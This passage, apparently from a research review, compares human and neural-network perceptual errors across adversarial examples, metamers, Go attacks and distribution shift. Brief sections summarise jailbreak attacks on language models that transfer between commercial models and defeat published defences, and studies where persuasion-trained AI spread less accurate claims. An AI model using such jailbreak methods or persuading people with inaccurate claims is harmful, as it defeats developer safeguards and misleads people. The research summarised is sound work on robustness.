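The improvement does not depend on tuning the blur to the benchmark. The researchers also built a filter from separate measurements of how well people see coarse and fine patterns, and the model scored 0.365 with that filter.

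Blurring also reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which was the human average. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if a network is to match human errors, because a network that makes fewer mistakes than people cannot share all of theirs. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a network could in principle reach a κ of 0.674 with the people in the benchmark, but only at an accuracy of about 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, κ must fall towards 0. Developers who aim for the highest accuracy are therefore likely to produce systems whose remaining errors differ from human ones.

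Some of the difference between people and networks therefore came from their input rather than from how they process it. The difference still matters in practice, because a network normally receives the sharp picture and can be misled by details that a person would not notice.

### Models available in 2026

The most recent large comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments and compared the results with the original ten people's answers. Thirty of the models were vision-language models, which accept pictures and text together. These received the list of 16 categories and answered in words. The other fifteen were encoders, which turn a picture into numbers but cannot choose among the categories, so the researchers fitted a simple classifier for them using the other 80 silhouettes.

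Athreya and Malladi compared each model with the whole group of people. Let m be 1 for a picture that the model got right and 0 for one that it got wrong, and let p be the share of the ten people who got that picture right. Then

κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. κ is high when a model fails on the pictures that many people also failed on.

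The average accuracy of the people was about 72%, and 34 of the 45 models exceeded it. Four of those 34 also reached the human-human ceiling of 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5. Half of the remaining 30 scored below 78% of the ceiling. A selection of the results shows how loosely accuracy and error consistency go together:

| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
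| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.738 | 0.315 |

The ceiling is an average over pairs of people, so a model can score above it without being more human than people are. In this group, κ between two people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model can also match what most people find difficult without having any one person's quirks. To check this, Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine, and the most typical person scored 0.616, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6.

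The overlap in errors varied widely between pairs of people, even though people share the same basic visual system. Among ten people who classified the same black shapes, one pair's errors overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. Random slips may explain some of this, but the result fits the view that people share kinds of failure more than individual mistakes.

The results for ResNet-50 suggest that the 2020 experiment underestimated networks' abilities. ResNet-50 recognised 54% of the silhouettes in that experiment and 74% in this one, after the researchers had fitted a classifier to other silhouettes. The network apparently already contained much of the information needed to recognise the shapes, but used it poorly when assigning its original labels.

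Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than its predecessor, but its κ with people was much lower. If that drop is real, people who had learned to predict the earlier model's errors could not rely on that intuition after upgrading. But the test used only 80 pictures, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, and the gap might shrink with more. The silhouettes and people's answers have also been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them.

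Models that made human-like errors on silhouettes did not necessarily answer like people on other tests, so a single score for how human-like a model is would be misleading. In another of Athreya and Malladi's tests, models saw photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with most people's choice 40% of the time. Always choosing the same position would have scored 39%, and people who repeated the test matched the usual choice about 86% of the time.

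Athreya and Malladi did not compare the models with each other, so we can't tell from their results whether current models still share errors as the older ones did. Another task provides some evidence of greater variety. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared people with 19 models on the same 210 portraits. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 did better than adults in their twenties and thirties, but newer models did about four weeks later. Some models leaned towards one answer, whatever the picture, more strongly than any person did. The models therefore varied more than the people in this respect, as the original claim predicts. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

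### Brief views and small sets of pictures

In most of these comparisons, including the silhouette test of 2026, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. In the 2021 benchmark, a noisy pattern then replaced the picture to interrupt further processing. The researchers limited viewing in this way because most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas people given more time could look again. The human errors are therefore those of a first glance, and they may have little in common with the mistakes a radiologist still makes after studying a scan for minutes.

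Showing people the images for longer would have drawbacks. They would make fewer mistakes, leaving less to compare, and Wolff and colleagues expect that a larger share of those mistakes would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand. Researchers would then need harder images, which people might misclassify because of errors in reasoning rather than perception.

The tests with brief views use pictures from only 16 familiar categories, and the largest single test contained 1,280 pictures. That is enough pictures to measure how much common errors overlap, but too few to count the different ways a network can fail. A failure that affects one picture in 10,000 would have only about a one-in-eight chance of appearing in a set of that size.

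## Experiments with inputs built to cause errors

Researchers can search for rare failures, rather than wait for them to turn up in a set of test pictures, by computing which small change to a picture would push a network furthest towards a wrong answer. This search can turn most pictures into adversarial examples for an ordinary image network, and many of these also fool other networks. Another kind of search has produced pictures that one network classifies confidently but most other networks cannot recognise.

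### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to simple addition. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Each change can be too small to see, but their combined effect grows with the number of inputs.

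A hypothetical classifier tells cats from dogs in colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, which makes 150,528 inputs. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means "cat". One picture gets a total of +3, which the usual conversion turns into a 95% probability of "cat". An attacker then shifts each value by 0.004, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 6, to −3, which gives a 95% probability of "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.016. This is why a network can classify pictures with ordinary noise correctly and still be easy to attack.

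Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their linear classifier had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing 3s from 7s. After the researchers changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits. Deep networks are not purely linear, but designers choose units that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. One deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

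This account predicts that a change that misleads one network will tend to mislead others that learn the same task, because they should end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When a much less linear kind of network replaced the linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. They also combined the answers of twelve networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The combination still misclassified 87.9% of the digits altered to fool just one of the twelve.

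Later tests contradicted part of the explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in adversarial directions than in random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) noted that some linear classifiers resist adversarial attacks. Small changes can add up to a large effect, but this does not fully explain why networks are so sensitive to particular changes.

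### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Suppose a task has two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) measures how strongly a pattern is present in picture x. The pattern is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each picture. The shape of an ear is robust, since no tiny change turns a cat's ear into a dog's. A faint texture spread across the picture may be useful without being robust. Standard training rewards a network for using either kind of pattern.

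To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for an entire training set, trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as calling every dog a cat, so anything the network learned from visible shapes would lower its test score. The network still correctly classified 43.7% of the test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. A network trained on the original pictures and labels scored 95.3%. The faint patterns must therefore carry information about what a photograph shows.

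Networks of different designs can learn the same patterns if those patterns are in the data, and a change that reverses a pattern will then mislead them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled pictures they had made using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The experiment covered only five architectures, but the result suggests that architecture influences which of the available patterns a network learns.

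Some adversarial examples have other causes. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and found them useless for training a good classifier. Those errors seem specific to a single network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

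It is also debatable whether relying on invisible patterns is a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that these patterns help networks classify new, natural pictures, and that people may miss them only because human perception is limited. If so, networks of many designs would fail in ways that people do not simply because the networks use information that people miss.

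### How far attacks transfer between architectures

When researchers began to use transformers for image recognition, several groups tested the new architecture and found that it was still vulnerable to adversarial examples. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) found that attacks computed on a transformer's own weights were extremely effective. But the same pictures did not always fool both transformers and convolutional networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that adversarial examples transferred well between similar networks but poorly from convolutional networks to transformers.

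More recent experiments show the same pattern. In *NAT* (2025), changes designed with one convolutional network fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0% of the time. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks transferred much better from a transformer to a convolutional network than in the other direction. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) had found the same asymmetry and suggested a possible reason, that transformers depend less on small local details. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks.

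Architecture therefore affects which inputs a network fails on, as the argument from varied designs predicts. But all these architectures fail in the same general way, and networks within each family also share many specific errors.

Measured transfer rates are better read as a minimum for how much weakness two networks share, since a low rate may only mean that the attack suited the second network badly. In *NAT*, using 40 queries per picture instead of one raised the success rate against transformers from 25.0% to 53.5%. Transfer also depends on the network used to design the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from correctly labeled adversarial examples so that it can resist them. Attacks designed with networks trained this way transferred better than those designed with standard ones, both within each architecture and between the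 two.

### Whether the same changes mislead people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten convolutional networks at once, some of which had an extra layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. They showed 38 people the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed each one with a series of noisy patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The changes shifted brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which was visible but did not hide the animal. As a control, they turned each change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of change the same but stopped it from lining up with the picture.

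The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that had not been used to design them, while the upside-down changes altered fewer than 1.5% of these networks' answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright changes than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment of this design in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In another condition of the 2018 study, both answers were wrong. For instance, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the intended animal more often than chance, so the changes did more than make pictures harder to see. People with unlimited time were generally not fooled.

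Veerabadran and colleagues later tested much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, without a time limit. In each of three experiments, almost 400 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked participants which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Participants could not succeed by always choosing the more distorted picture, because the right choice depended on the question.

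People's choices in that experiment followed the alterations about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alterations, they did so in 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. A network that had not helped design the alterations followed them 85.3% of the time. People therefore have some of the same sensitivity, but so little that it took hundreds of participants to detect.

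Researchers disagree about how well people understand these errors. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could often guess which label a machine had given to a picture designed to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that agreement between people and the machine was weak and varied greatly across participants and pictures. It fell to near chance when they controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and answer options. Some participants had apparently guessed from superficial features such as colour. A person who can guess a fooled network's answer may still be unable to predict which pictures will fool it.

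Adversarially trained networks can produce image changes that affect people far more than those produced with standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter pictures from nine animal categories and showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds. With the largest changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with a standard network had almost no effect. A few susceptible people could not account for an effect on 90% of answers, so the weakness appears to be widespread.

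These changes were larger than most of those that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Spread evenly over the picture, they would shift every colour value by about 20 brightness steps. It is therefore debatable whether people made a mistake, since "frog" may be a reasonable answer if the changes in effect add a faint frog to a picture of a dog. However, blending in real pictures of the target animal with the same amount of change had no effect, so the networks' changes were unusually efficient at altering what people see.

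### Attackers can study a network but not a brain

Researchers who have a network's weights can calculate how each pixel affects its output. They can't do this for a brain, so they have to use some other system to design an attack and hope that it also works on people. Comparing the success of such an attack with the success of one computed from a network's own weights would be misleading.

It is fairer to compare people with a network whose weights the attackers did not use, such as the one that followed the smallest changes 85.3% of the time. The gap is still large, but this comparison also favours people, because such a network resembles the ones used to design the attack more than a brain does. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second copy of their adversarially trained network, which had started from different random numbers. Changes typically had to be about twice as large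 to affect people as much as they affected this copy.

Elsayed and colleagues suggested two possible explanations for why people with more time resist these attacks. The brain's many feedback connections, which the networks in the study lacked, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other pictures, which no one can find by studying networks without feedback. Researchers cannot easily determine which explanation is right from behavioural experiments alone.

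Recordings from animals provide some indirect evidence that people may be more vulnerable than the transfer experiments suggest, though no one knows by how much. Gaziv and colleagues cite work on primates in which individual sites in the visual system were about as sensitive to specially designed changes as units in adversarially trained networks. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a study that trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques, then used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded to the pictures as predicted, although the changes were not subtle.

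### Pictures that only one network recognises

In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same, as when a mixture of red and green light matches a pure yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues created the equivalent for networks. They recorded a network's activity at one layer while it processed a photograph, then adjusted a picture of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. Every later layer then responded to the two pictures in nearly the same way, and the network gave both the same label.

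When Feather and colleagues matched a network's activity at an early layer, the metamer looked much like the photograph, but most metamers matched at a late layer looked like noise. People who had to sort the metamers into 16 categories did little better than chance on those from the latest layers. This was true of all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, and people had similar trouble with metamers from two networks trained to recognise spoken words. Training on restyled pictures, which had made networks rely more on shape, as people do, in earlier experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

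The researchers then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Most could not recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the metamers, other networks tended to recognise the same ones as people did. Each network therefore seems to ignore differences that matter both to people and to other networks. If all networks differed from people in the same way, they should have recognised one another's metamers even when people could not. This is the clearest experimental evidence that individual networks have failures of their own. Architecture is probably not the only cause, since the networks included several ResNet-50s that were trained differently.

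Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, although those generated from its late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Feather and colleagues concluded that this training removes some of a network's peculiarities.

They also acknowledged that each person might have similar peculiarities, but doubted it because changes to training and architecture had reduced those of networks. This shows that a system can recognise objects with fewer peculiarities, but not that brains lack them. Researchers cannot test whether brains have them because they cannot generate metamers from a brain. *MAME* describes a way to search for metamers using people's judgements as feedback, which could eventually allow a more direct comparison. Until then, metamers are evidence that networks differ from one another, but not that they differ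 more than people do.

Networks can share many adversarial examples yet fail to recognise one another's metamers. One likely reason is that adversarial examples stay close to natural photographs, to which networks trained on similar data tend to respond similarly. Late-layer metamers can be unlike any photograph, and training does little to make networks respond alike to such pictures. The methods also contribute to the difference. Elsayed and colleagues searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once, which favours shared weaknesses, whereas a metamer is designed around a single network and reflects whatever is peculiar to it. Neither adversarial examples nor metamers show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

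### A common flaw in Go programs

The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo reacted too late to save the stones, whereas a competent human player would have noticed the danger. Human experts could learn the method and beat leading programs without help from a computer.

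*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on the kind of position the attack exploits, another repeatedly attacked and retrained it, and the third replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the original attacker, but none withstood newly trained ones. One new attacker won with a slight variation on the old strategy, and its training took only 8% of the computing power used to train the defence.

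Since the transformer was vulnerable too, convolution cannot be the only cause. Another possible cause is that these programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, so they may rarely encounter the strategy. The failure was hard to foresee while people judged the programs by their results against ordinary opponents, but players who know about it can now cause it almost at will.

### Robustness of recent systems

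The transfer experiments of 2025 and 2026 show that ordinary image networks are still easy to fool. Adversarial training only partly solves this problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified about 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks. They estimated from a small test with people that human accuracy on the attacked pictures would level off at around 90%, because some attacks change a small picture so much that its original label no longer fits. A perfect score would therefore not be a sensible goal.

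Attacks on language models use text, often to make a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to design such text, much of which looked like gibberish to people. It also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have, succeeding on about two-thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The models have broadly similar architectures, and the difference may be due to how their developers trained them to refuse.

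Defences have improved since then, but determined attackers can still defeat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But in tests involving biological misuse, the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Such tests measure how hard a failure is to find, but cannot guarantee that none remains.

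### Persuading people

Language can manipulate people too, and a manipulator can learn what works from their responses, without access to their brains. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues measured how conversations with language models changed the political views of nearly 77,000 people. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, so some people probably moved towards false beliefs. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

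A person who changes their mind because of a good argument has made no mistake, so persuasion is not always a failure. The studies also measure average changes in opinion or giving, whereas tests of attacks on language models usually measure how often a model does something it should have refused. Comparing the two kinds of result therefore cannot show whether people or models are easier to manipulate.

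Attackers have some advantages against a model that they lack against a person. They can try thousands of messages, starting afresh each time, while a person remembers earlier attempts and may become suspicious. A message that works can be reused against every copy of the same model with the same safeguards, although random variation in the model's answers may make it fail on some attempts. People differ from one another, so a message that persuades some of them won't persuade others.

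## Experiments that change the conditions

Networks also fail without being attacked, when people use them in conditions that differ from those they were trained in. Researchers study these distribution shifts by testing networks on pictures from a new source or by adding noise or blur, and they sometimes show people the same pictures. Some of the failures come from the training data, and many networks are likely to share them. Other failures differ even between networks of the same design.

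### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Many failures under distribution shift come from shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes rather than their appearance, a rule that worked for every training picture.

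Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a convolutional network had learned a shortcut that could harm patients. They trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions it had trained on, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

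The reason was that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). More than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would score 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two sources apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. A metal marker that technicians place on the patient was one clue, but most parts of the image revealed the source without it.

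A network cannot improve its score by recognising the source of an X-ray when all the X-rays come from one place. When the pneumonia network was tested on each institution separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It was therefore no better at detecting pneumonia in familiar hospitals than in Indiana, and the score of 0.931 had overstated its ability.

Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by building sets of 20,000 patients, each with a 5% pneumonia rate, and varying how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the cases were divided equally, the network scored 0.739 at the training institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Making the shortcut more useful raised the score at the training institutions and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases,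 so those scores are imprecise, but the same pattern appeared when most cases came from NIH.

Architecture can rule out some shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network would not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. But any network that can detect the differences between hospitals could learn the pneumonia shortcut, so networks of many designs might fail in the same way. Someone who knew about the shortcut could predict the failure, but the shortcut is difficult to discover. Zech and colleagues realised only after inspecting X-rays by hand that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored one department's pictures with light and dark reversed.

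Removing the obvious clues from an image does not always stop a network from learning shortcuts. In 2021, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that networks trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia still learned to recognise the source of an X-ray after researchers cropped the image to the lungs. *RoentMod* (2025) tested current diagnostic models on artificially modified chest X-rays and found signs that they may also rely on shortcuts.

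However, a network can contain information about a hospital without relying on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large networks for analysing tissue samples, in which several grouped pictures more by medical centre than by biology. It also describes an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one such network's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

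Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount an unpublished experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by smelling the different paints. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision.

### Distorted pictures in 2018

Early experiments with distorted pictures showed a large human advantage. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known convolutional networks on twelve kinds of distortion, using 82,880 human answers. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better when contrast was low, and much better with random noise, blur or rotation.

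The networks also made different kinds of mistakes from people. As pictures became harder to recognise, people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. One network called almost every very noisy picture a bottle, but answered mostly "dog" or "bird" for another type of distortion.

The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. Each network became much better than people at recognising pictures with the distortion it had trained on, but this rarely helped with other distortions. For example, "salt-and-pepper" noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on one did little better than guessing on the other. Even networks trained on eight distortions recognised only 11% to 14% of pictures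 with the kind of noise they had not trained on. A network trained on that noise recognised more than 70%.

### Where networks have overtaken people

Many current networks learn from enormous collections of web pictures, including plenty of noisy and blurred ones, so a good score on the older tests may mean only that the distortions are no longer new to the network. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. It tested 58 networks and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than the 200 milliseconds of the earlier experiments. The table gives the percentage of pictures recognised, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. ResNet-50 represents older networks trained only on ImageNet.

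| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic made of other pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Shifted segments and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Bent vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Patches of other pictures on top | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

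The best network beat the average person on every distortion and the best person on four of the six. This column slightly favours networks because the best one is chosen separately for each row, but a single network also averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human scores.

People still outperformed networks on mosaics, but only negligibly on shifted segments. The best person also beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Xu and colleagues reanalyzed the 2021 benchmark and found that people were also often more accurate than networks on heavily blurred pictures. Mosaics and heavy blur both make fine detail useless or misleading, so people may do better because they rely more on overall shape.

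Some of the networks' success may depend on shortcuts. At the highest strength, the patches covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the networks used whatever background remained visible. A network that relies on background could still fail when an object appears somewhere unusual. The networks' errors still overlapped only modestly with people's.

Li and colleagues also found that networks differed more in accuracy on the new distortions than on older tests of distribution shift. Across nine networks trained on the same collection of web pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on the new distortions and about 10 on the older tests. Networks also had different weak points. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than a large convolutional network on the checkerboard pictures (84% against 77%), but much worse on those with shifted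 segments (46% against 72%).

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, were among the newest models in this comparison, so later models may have removed some of the remaining human advantages. The results also apply only to naming the main object in a picture. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about pictures are still sensitive to distortions people can often handle, although mild distortion sometimes improves the models' accuracy.

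### Networks that differ only in their random numbers

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. If many sets of weights would do equally well on the usual test, the seed can determine which of them training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call such a training process underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

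Underspecification differs from the pneumonia shortcut. Using the hospital as a clue raised the network's test score, so training on those X-rays favoured that shortcut in any network. In an underspecified process, the data do not favour one rule over another, so networks with similar test scores can learn different rules.

To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. They also tested 30 copies of a larger network, which had all learned from the same 300 million pictures and differed only in the random choices made in a final round of training. They stress-tested every copy on sets of strongly distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

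| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of the larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.7) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

A standard deviation of 2.4 means that most copies of ResNet-50 recognised between about 15% and 25% of the pixelated pictures, even though their ordinary test scores were almost identical. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best on distorted pictures, and a copy that did well on one distortion was not reliably better on the others.

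Average accuracy can hide further differences between copies of the same network. All the copies of ResNet-50 scored about the same on ObjectNet, but pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies of the larger, more accurate network disagreed less, on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ordinary photographs.

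The copies still shared many errors. On the full set of ordinary photographs, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of pictures. With 75.9% accuracy and unrelated errors, exactly one copy would have been right on about 37% of pictures (2 × 0.759 × 0.241), and the two would also have given different wrong answers on some of the pictures they both got wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in a medical system designed for use with patients. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The researchers then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on these pictures than on the standard test, and the smaller number of pictures (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the extra variation.

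Two of the ten networks showed why this could matter in a clinic. On each familiar type of camera, the probabilities they gave matched the true rate of disease almost equally well, but on the new camera the match differed markedly between them. A hospital with the new camera could not have told from the standard test which to choose. A similar experiment with networks that classify skin conditions gave weaker evidence, with unusual variation for only one skin type.

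The seed can also affect which shortcuts a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and adapted each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The adapted models matched human ratings about equally well but differed in how strongly they associated professions with gender, for example in whether they treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

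Copies of a network can also differ internally. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual Differences among Deep Neural Network Models*, trained image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were similarly accurate, but their middle and later layers represented the same pictures in substantially different ways. Such differences do not always affect a network's answers, but they may help explain why copies that agree on familiar pictures can disagree on unusual ones.

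More recent evidence from language models points to greater consistency. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, using ten seeds for each size. Training generally went similarly across seeds, although a few runs turned out very differently. This is only weak evidence against underspecification, because the study did not focus on stress tests like those of D'Amour and colleagues, and its models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

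These experiments show that networks can fail in different ways even when they share an architecture, training data and a training objective, so counting architectures would underestimate the variety of failures. This complicates the argument from varied designs, because it also weakens the idea that a shared design ensures shared failures, in people as well as in networks. D'Amour and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether such networks vary more than people do.

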